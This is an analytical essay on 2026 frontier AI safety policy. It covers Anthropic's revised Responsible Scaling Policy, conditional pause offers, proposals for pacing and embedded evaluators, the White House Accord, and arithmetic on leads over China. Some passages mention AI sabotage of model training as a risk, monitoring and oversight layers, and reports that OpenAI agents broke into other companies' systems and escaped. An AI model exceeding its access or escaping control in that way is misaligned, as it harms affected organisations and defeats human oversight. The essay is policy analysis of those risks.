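Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

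| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
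| Sabotage important work, such as the training or testing of later models | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish the results | Make a strong argument that no state, insider or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe |

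Anthropic's own plan mostly consists of keeping existing protections, doing research and reporting. The requirement to show that the danger is under control is now among its recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the policy institute GovAI, note that the company also weakened its commitments on future security. The old policy required Anthropic to have protection against theft by state-level attackers before going beyond the higher thresholds, but the new one only recommends it.

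Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was getting harder to be confident about this and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, since the required security was already in place, but Anthropic would have had to make the written case, which version 3.0 no longer requires at this level.

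In return, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain how dangerous its models are and why it considers the danger justified. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so, compare its safeguards with theirs, and list what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Such a report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the company's governance. Anthropic also committed to publishing a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which it will grade itself.

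### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The promise applies in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

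Anthropic made no promise for the case in between, where a competitor is close behind and careless. It wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. So the company has promised to wait in the situations where it would lose least by waiting, and remains free to continue in the one it expects. That follows from its argument, because a clear leader can delay without losing the lead, and a delay to match careful rivals does not reward a careless one. The conditional offer of June 2026 follows much the same logic.

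The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the appendix, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it is free to continue.

Press summaries made the remaining promises sound firmer than they are. Slashdot reported that Anthropic had committed to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts. For ordinary improvements, the policy requires Anthropic only to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, if the cost is similar or lower. Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

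Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that the company was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, adds in an appendix that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. This states an intention without specifying what would trigger a pause, so it commits Anthropic to very little. But the delay Amodei announced in November, which he presented as the company's own choice, was the kind of pause the appendix describes.

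The July version also defined a highly capable model. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is a defensible definition of runaway progress, but it means that the two promises to delay may not apply until very late.

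### The reasons the company gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training, and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

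When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had hoped in 2023 that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. But it said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and the higher safeguards looked very hard to achieve without help.

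Anthropic used biology as its example of the testing problem. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It could not argue that the risk was high either, because passing those tests does not show that a model would help anyone build a biological weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies end.

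On security, Anthropic cited a study in which the think tank RAND concluded that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But nine months earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had written that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. It had not yet defined the higher safeguards in any detail, which may be why it believed this.

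### What Karnofsky added

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and, as Williams and Freund note, defended it in a detailed blog post. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he started pushing for this change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. Speaking for himself, he denied that the change was a response to a sudden rise in danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation, and described it mainly as fixing a bad design.

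Karnofsky argued that the promise to pause made Anthropic worse at judging risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop, which would do it enormous harm and, he thought, bring the public little benefit. Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that the model lacked the relevant ability or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think they had made unreasonable judgments so far, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

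He also thought the higher targets were useless as motivation. The ASL-3 work had gone well because the goal was difficult but achievable, and busy people in many departments had cooperated on software that blocks dangerous requests. For the next level, Anthropic would need to keep out state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that the effect would be the same. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline did not arrive. He also worried that the emphasis on preventing the theft of model weights had drawn effort away from duller security work that protects against many kinds of attack.

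Karnofsky also worried that pausing alone would hurt Anthropic's credibility. He expects a long period in which the company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. If it paused then, he argued, people would think it deluded, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He added that a company near the front is more credible when it asks everyone to slow down than one that has dropped out. He accepts that a lone pause might be right one day, as a way to sound the alarm, but he does not trust anyone to specify the right conditions in advance.

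These problems are real, but not all of them support his conclusion. Risk assessments come under pressure because the company that would have to pause also decides whether its model is dangerous. Dropping the promise to pause would relieve that pressure, but so would letting somebody else decide. Anthropic responds that no well-established organisation does this kind of review. It has since given the Trust some say over who the reviewers are, but it has not given outsiders the power to stop anything.

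The argument that state-proof security will not be ready in time is harder to accept by itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, which is what would happen if that security were not ready. The delay is a reason to continue only with a further premise, such as that less careful rivals would take over or that nobody would believe the warning. Karnofsky does hold that rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and his case depends heavily on this.

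He also argued that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies, and that Anthropic shares the blame for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. That impression was reasonable, because the 2023 document contains the words "we commit to pause" in bold type and a plan to pay for the pause. By 2025 a careful reader of the footnotes would have known better, but the company still described the policy on its opening page as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

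### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will have far less effect.

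The critics also argue that if, as Anthropic says, competition keeps any company from acting alone, the remedy is regulation that binds them all, and Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Amodei's call in June for a government power to block dangerous models partly answers this criticism, though it came after Anthropic had dropped its promise. The argument about rivals also didn't require Anthropic to give up as much as it did. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level, without losing much ground to rivals. Anthropic now sets its own goals and assesses its own progress toward them.

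In the company's defence, they consider its options. Anthropic could have honoured the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in exchange. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses internally but has not released, and they point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

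Their defence is persuasive if the promise was already worthless, but less so if it had even a small chance of working, because a company that might have to stop has a strong reason to get its safeguards ready early. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will provide enough pressure, though he concedes they are weaker incentives than the threat of a halt.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

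Williams and Freund fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's withdrawal but not its new reporting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and by 2025 both policies already allowed the companies to take rivals' actions into account.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those of Anthropic's 2024 exception, which a rival could trigger just by being on track to cross a threshold, and which set no minimum level for the safeguards.

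In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because it said they do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar division between its own plans and industry-wide recommendations in February 2026, which partly brought it into line with a competitor that had never promised as much.

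Clauses like these allow companies to take fewer precautions when one competitor is careless. If a developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own to a level just above that developer's, provided it judges the extra risk to be small. Google DeepMind can decline to adopt protections that the careless developer has skipped. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors are careful, and neither condition holds if even one careless competitor is close behind.

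## Would they stop if their rivals did?

If one careless competitor is a reason to take fewer precautions, competitors that have verifiably stopped should be a reason to stop too. Hassabis accepted this in January 2026 and Anthropic in June, and in September prominent figures at four companies publicly supported slowing down together. But the restraint they supported became milder as more of them agreed to it. Hassabis had been asked about a worldwide pause, and by the end of September six companies had signed a one-page set of promises about audits.

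### Two conversations at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied.

He spent most of his answer describing an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. He had always hoped that the best researchers would finish the work there together when artificial general intelligence was close. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help to decide what the technology was for. The work would slow down but not pause. He added that it was no use for one company, one nation or even the West to pause unless the whole world agreed, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". Minimum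 standards are much less than a pause, so it is unclear whether his condition was a worldwide agreement to pause or only an agreement on standards.

The writer Robert Wright, quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called this "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. Wright's point is fair. Chang had also asked only what Hassabis would advocate, and Hassabis could hardly have promised more, because a halt at Google would have needed Pichai's approval. His other objection to moratoriums, that hardware keeps improving while they last, applies even if everyone joins, but he did not raise it with Chang, so he apparently does not think it rules out every joint pause.

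Hassabis also appeared with Amodei at Davos, in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. The World Economic Forum later published it as a podcast. Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence was five to ten years away, while Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, "so that we can get this right societally", but that it would take some coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and asked why they could not slow down to it.

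"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei answered that they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to make. He said that if the United States refused to sell chips to those adversaries, the only competition left would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

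On this account, domestic rivals are almost no reason to keep going, because the American companies could settle things among themselves. Only foreign competition prevents them from slowing down. Yet a month later Kaplan defended the withdrawal of Anthropic's promise to pause by citing competitors in general, not only foreign ones. Perhaps Amodei was thinking only of Hassabis. Earlier in the session he had likened Google to Anthropic because researchers lead both, and he did not mention Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg when he talked about working it out. An understanding between two companies would achieve little if three others carried on.

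### What Anthropic offered in June

Anthropic put its offer in writing at the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the essay is about how much of its own work the company had already handed to AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The tasks that the best models could complete were doubling in length roughly every four months. Favaro and Clark thought the industry was probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the direction. They also thought it plausible that systems would later build their own successors. They warned that the rare misbehaviour of today's models might then grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

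They concluded that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. For a pause to mean anything, several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If systems for checking this existed and the other developers verifiably slowed down or paused, Anthropic expected to do the same. In the meantime, it committed to researching such systems and organising conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

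The terms of such a pause are still largely undefined. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not propose answers. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, under which a failed safety test stops work on similar models everywhere, would supply the trigger and the condition for lifting the pause, but nobody has been named to adjudicate. Favaro and Clark's essay also does not define which developers count as "near" the frontier. The more companies the term covers, the more of them can block a pause by refusing to join.

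Verification is the hardest part of a joint pause. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many innocent uses. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead".

A company that offers to stop if its rivals stop is in effect claiming to be in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side would rather cooperate, provided the other does. But the incentives that Favaro and Clark describe are those of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating even when the other keeps its word. They rely on verification to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

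Inspectors could achieve this without catching every hidden training run. Suppose a company gains three times as much from training in secret undetected as it loses if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if inspectors catch fewer than three in four hidden runs. If the gain is 99 times the loss, inspectors have to catch 99 in 100. So the more valuable a company thinks the lead is, the better the inspection it will demand before it stops, and these companies value the lead very highly.

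Time is also short. Favaro and Clark thought verification was possible in principle, and cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. But they wrote that such arrangements took decades to build, and "we don't have that long". Given their forecast, the conditions for Anthropic's pause may not be met until after the danger it is meant to address has arrived. The offer to pause matters only if somebody quickly builds a cruder system of checks and Anthropic accepts it.

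The essay is milder about stopping alone than Amodei's 2025 podcast remark or the policy Anthropic had published in February. Favaro and Clark conceded that nothing prevents Anthropic from stopping when they wrote that a pause by one company was "achievable immediately". But they argued that such a pause would accomplish much less, because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing.

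OpenAI replied that governments, not companies, must decide such things. Altman had taken a similar position before the Senate in 2023, when he asked for an agency that could license powerful systems. The position is reasonable, since few people would want a handful of chief executives to decide privately how fast AI develops. But it made the conditions for a pause stricter, because Anthropic was waiting for its rivals and a way to check on them, while OpenAI also wanted a government to act at a time when Trump was resisting new rules on AI.

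The next push came from the companies' own staff, more than 1,200 of whom signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July. The petition could not bind their employers, but it made it harder for any chief executive to claim that nobody at his rivals wanted to slow down. Two months later, Amodei borrowed the petition's name for the title of his essay.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Its three-step plan differs from the June offer mainly in that the first step does not depend on anyone else.

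That step is for each frontier AI company to give a team from an independent organisation, such as the testing group METR, much the same access as its own employees. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. OpenAI made the same commitment within days.

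Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law made this difficult. Then, or at the same time, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that without one, the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

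The evaluators partly provide the verification the June essay called for, at least among American companies. A METR employee with a badge and a laptop at OpenAI would have a fair chance of noticing a large training run that OpenAI had promised not to start. But letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a company down. Any slowing would come from the later coordination, and the word "unchecked" leaves it unclear whether even that would limit progress that evaluators had checked.

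Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is probably a large part of its appeal, since the leading company would keep its lead if every company slowed by the same amount.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." At half past twelve, Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was "correct for meeting this critical moment". None of the three messages included a rate, a date or a condition.

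Berkowitz was surprised by Musk, who had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That can be true only of recent calls, because Musk signed the 2023 open letter. In an interview with The Economist in the summer, Musk proposed that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models. He doubted that officials understood the technology well enough to decide what should be released, and thought rivals had a good incentive to find faults. They do, but they also have an incentive to report faults that don't exist. Such a review could delay a release by a week or two, but it would not affect training.

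Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because measures such as monitoring have significant costs that he considered worth accepting. He also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Since OpenAI has several American rivals, his position comes close to rejecting the argument Pichai gave in 2023. Altman told Fortune the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

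A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised in a post to advocate for international approaches to several problems, including "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He said OpenAI was also willing to work with other frontier laboratories, with or without government support. This was a change from June, when the company had wanted governments to decide. Lehane did not say that OpenAI would stop if its rivals did.

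Google's position is harder to establish. Berkowitz counted its laboratory among the four that had endorsed a slower pace, based on a message from Hassabis. The message did not come from Pichai or Kavukcuoglu, who would have to carry out a slowdown.

The offers of 2026 compare as follows.

| Who made it | Who else must act | Who would check | What the speaker undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | All the other big AI companies, and ultimately the whole world | Nobody named | To advocate a pause |
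| Amodei at Davos, January | Foreign adversaries, unless a ban on chip sales holds them back | Nobody named | Nothing definite, though he was confident of an understanding with Hassabis |
| Anthropic, June | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | The developers themselves, using systems that do not yet exist | It "expects" to slow or pause, and will do research on verification |
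| OpenAI, September | Other frontier laboratories and, preferably, governments | Independent assessors, under national rules | To advocate a way of deciding when to slow or stop |
| Amodei, September: evaluators | Nobody | Outside evaluators inside each company | To admit them at once |
| Amodei, September: coordination | Frontier companies in democracies, then authoritarian governments | The same evaluators at home; abroad, unsettled | To seek common standards and limits on speed |

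Only the admission of evaluators is both definite and free of conditions. It is also the undertaking that slows a company least.

The timing gives some reason for suspicion. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspected an attempt at regulatory capture and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. These suspicions may be justified, but the executives could also be sincere. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which would alarm a chief executive whether or not an election was coming.

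### Meta and Microsoft stay out

Zuckerberg publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown within four days of the essay. In a post on X that Huamani quotes, he argued that every company already had the duty and the incentive to go no faster than it safely could, and that each could ensure this on its own. He added that companies faced significant liability if their models caused harm.

Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei's claim at Davos that companies could not slow down because others would not. He says that any company that needs to slow down already can. If he is right, no company needs a joint pause, and none can blame its rivals for its speed. But his argument depends on liability being a strong enough incentive. A company can lose no more in court than it owns, so the prospect of being sued does little to deter it from risking an unlikely disaster that would cost many times its value. Zuckerberg's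 argument therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the dangers that Wang, his own chief AI officer, described two months later.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a similar case. Nvidia sells most of the other companies their chips, so it would lose sales if they all trained less. He thought each company should pace itself until it was confident of releasing something the market would appreciate, and he said, "We don't need any new laws."

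Microsoft was more sympathetic. According to Huamani, Nadella welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he wrote that a handful of entities must not control the process, and that it needed representation from many countries and fields, including universities. His worry is sensible, since the market leaders drew up the plan and might well write rules that suited them. But his condition would take a long time to meet, and he did not say what Microsoft would do until then. Suleyman shared the aim of building advanced AI safely, but complained that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes AI harder to control.

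Neither Meta nor Microsoft offered to pause if its rivals did. Meta rejected the idea of acting together, while Microsoft accepted slowing down in principle and asked for a broader body to oversee it.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump brought the companies together at the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here is only Trump's name for AI in general. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed for their companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed in place of Altman, who was giving a keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft did not sign.

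The accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. It looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not break into systems they are not supposed to enter.
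- A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that problems are fixed.

None of these four layers limits pace. A company could follow all of them while training the largest model it could afford as fast as it could. The duty to fix problems comes closest to slowing a company down, because a serious fault might take months to correct. But nothing in Mascellino's account obliges a company to stop training in the meantime, and the company's own board would have to insist on it.

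The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could become useful because companies would need somewhere to negotiate a joint slowdown, and Trump supports them even though he opposes regulation. For now, any company can leave the accord without a penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

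The accord does not mention slowing down, so both sides of the September argument could sign it. Zuckerberg and Huang gave up nothing they had defended two weeks earlier. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Although Amodei had just asked the companies in the AI race to slow down, he also said that everyone needed to work together "to make sure we can win (the AI race) and win safely".

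In November Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity. An outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may see only what the company chooses to show, when it chooses to show it. Evaluators who work in the building can also see what happens between audits, so only they would be much help in checking whether a company had secretly continued training.

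### From pausing to pacing

The wording changed along with the offers. In January, Chang asked about a pause and Hassabis accepted the word. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote about slowing down or temporarily pausing. By September, both Amodei and Altman were insisting that pacing did not mean stopping.

To pause, a company has to stop doing something definite, such as a training run. It may hide the run, but there is still a fact about whether the run is under way. Pacing, as Altman describes it, means going more slowly than the company otherwise could, and nobody outside the company knows how fast that is. A company could double its rate of progress and still be pacing itself if it could have tripled it.

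Amodei's version is easier to check because he defines pacing by what companies do with the time. They must take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators must confirm that they have. Evaluators can examine whether the safety work is finished, but somebody has to decide how much is enough, and Amodei's definition does not settle whose judgment prevails if a company and its evaluators disagree. The June essay insisted that a pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Pacing needs the same three specifications, and in September neither Amodei nor those who endorsed him provided them.

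There are still good arguments for pacing. Researchers can keep studying new models as they appear. Pacing also avoids what Hassabis feared, that everybody would start racing at once when a moratorium ended. Companies can keep earning money, so they are more likely to agree and less likely to cheat. For someone who believes a full stop will never happen, a modest slowdown that does happen is better.

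In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would restrict how fast companies can go, and as laws they would bind Meta and Microsoft as well as the companies that had volunteered. The proposal goes well beyond the accord he signed in September.

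### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In the same essay, Amodei still rejected a pause, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". These are two claims that need different kinds of support. A pause is infeasible if others will not join or cannot be trusted to keep to it, and undesirable if it would be bad even when they do.

The difference would become clear if the June conditions were met, meaning that every developer near the frontier, in China as well as in America, had stopped training and inspectors had confirmed it. A pause would then be feasible, because it would already be happening. It would also remove, at least while it lasted, one of the three grounds Amodei gave in November, the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first. His other two grounds, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, would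 remain, because neither depends on trusting rivals.

Delayed benefits are not a strong argument against a temporary joint pause, because pacing delays them too. A one-year pause would make patients wait as long as a slowdown that delays progress by one year. In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and he was willing to accept the delay. So the lost benefits cannot explain why he supports pacing but rejects a pause.

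The belief that AI can be built safely is a reason not to give it up for good, but it is not a reason to refuse a temporary pause, particularly for someone who thinks safety requires more time than the companies are now taking. Amodei could reply that safety researchers need new models to study, but he wrote in September that the current ones were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could keep studying those during a pause.

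Amodei has another reason for wanting Anthropic to keep going, which he calls the Race to the Top. A company that shows careful practices are possible attracts the best staff and customers, and its competitors then copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He believes this works better for the company in the lead, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but if everybody stopped together, Anthropic would keep its place and its rivals could go on copying it.

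Amodei may have meant only an indefinite halt by "pausing." In that case the June offer still stands, and he would accept a pause of some months if everyone joined and inspectors confirmed it. This more charitable reading fits his decision to delay Anthropic's next model by six weeks. But Favaro and Clark had written for Anthropic that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world, and Amodei made no exception for temporary pauses when he called pausing undesirable. If he meant what he wrote, Anthropic would not stop merely because its rivals had.

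## How much of the argument rests on China?

A week after calling a pause undesirable, Amodei said he would back a pause in frontier development only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). So the June offer apparently still stands, and the pause he thinks undesirable is one without China.

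By then Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed a slower pace, at least in words. That left China as the untrusted party Amodei had named most plainly. He has called it the "toughest dilemma".

### Slowing by no more than the lead

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing by more could let those projects pull ahead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He wrote that Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

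He had made a similar argument in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, America would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate others, and then there would be "no options". So he presumably doesn't want democracies to use up their whole lead, because that would leave the two sides level.

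There is little evidence for the claim that Chinese developers would be more careless. The agents that escaped in the summer were OpenAI's, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents make it hard to say that American companies are carefully preventing the problem, though they do not show that Chinese companies are any safer.

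Bauschard disputes the military claim. He points out that a better model does not produce drones by itself, since a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. That criticism is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes allows for both outcomes. But Bauschard is right that "a lead in AI" is vague. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories, and only some gaps would let one side defeat the other.

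Even if Amodei is right about all of this, the argument applies to countries more than to companies. If Anthropic stopped for a year and OpenAI and Google did not, America would still have those two companies' lead over China. The American lead would shrink only by as much as Anthropic had been ahead of them. Competition with China is therefore a reason for the democracies not to slow down too much together, but a poor reason for any one company to refuse to stop. A leader who refuses has to justify it by competition from domestic rivals instead.

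### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's rule follows from arithmetic. A leader is L months ahead if its rival would need L months at full speed to reach the leader's current position. If the leader slows to a fraction s of full speed and the rival does not slow down, the rival gains 1 − s months of ground each month and catches up after L/(1 − s) months. For example, a leader six months ahead that drops to half speed loses half a month of its lead each month, so the lead lasts twelve months.

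| Leader's speed | How long a six-month lead lasts | How long a two-year lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | 2 years |
| 50% | 12 months | 4 years |
| 75% | 2 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 5 years | 20 years |

A milder slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total time gained by the moment the rival catches up still equals the original lead. A company with a six-month lead that works at half speed does six months' work in twelve months, which gives it six extra months for safety. At 90% of full speed, it gains the same six months over five years.

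Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but a six-month lead over China allows for at most six months. To get the rest, he needs either China's agreement or a longer lead.

The calculation assumes that the rival stays at full speed and gains nothing from the leader's work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues instead that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. One way to draw on a model is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. If half of any American slowdown passed through to China, halving America's speed would reduce China's to three-quarters. The six-month lead would then last two years instead of one, and the leader would gain twelve months instead of six. The one-half figure is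 only an illustration, but with any effect of this kind, slowing down would use up the lead more slowly than Amodei's rule implies.

The formula also counts every month of progress as equal, which becomes doubtful once AI does much of the research. A leader whose AI is better at research may then pull away from a rival only a few months behind, and would give up some of that advantage by slowing down. But a rival with far fewer chips may never have matched the leader's speed.

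### Estimates of the American lead

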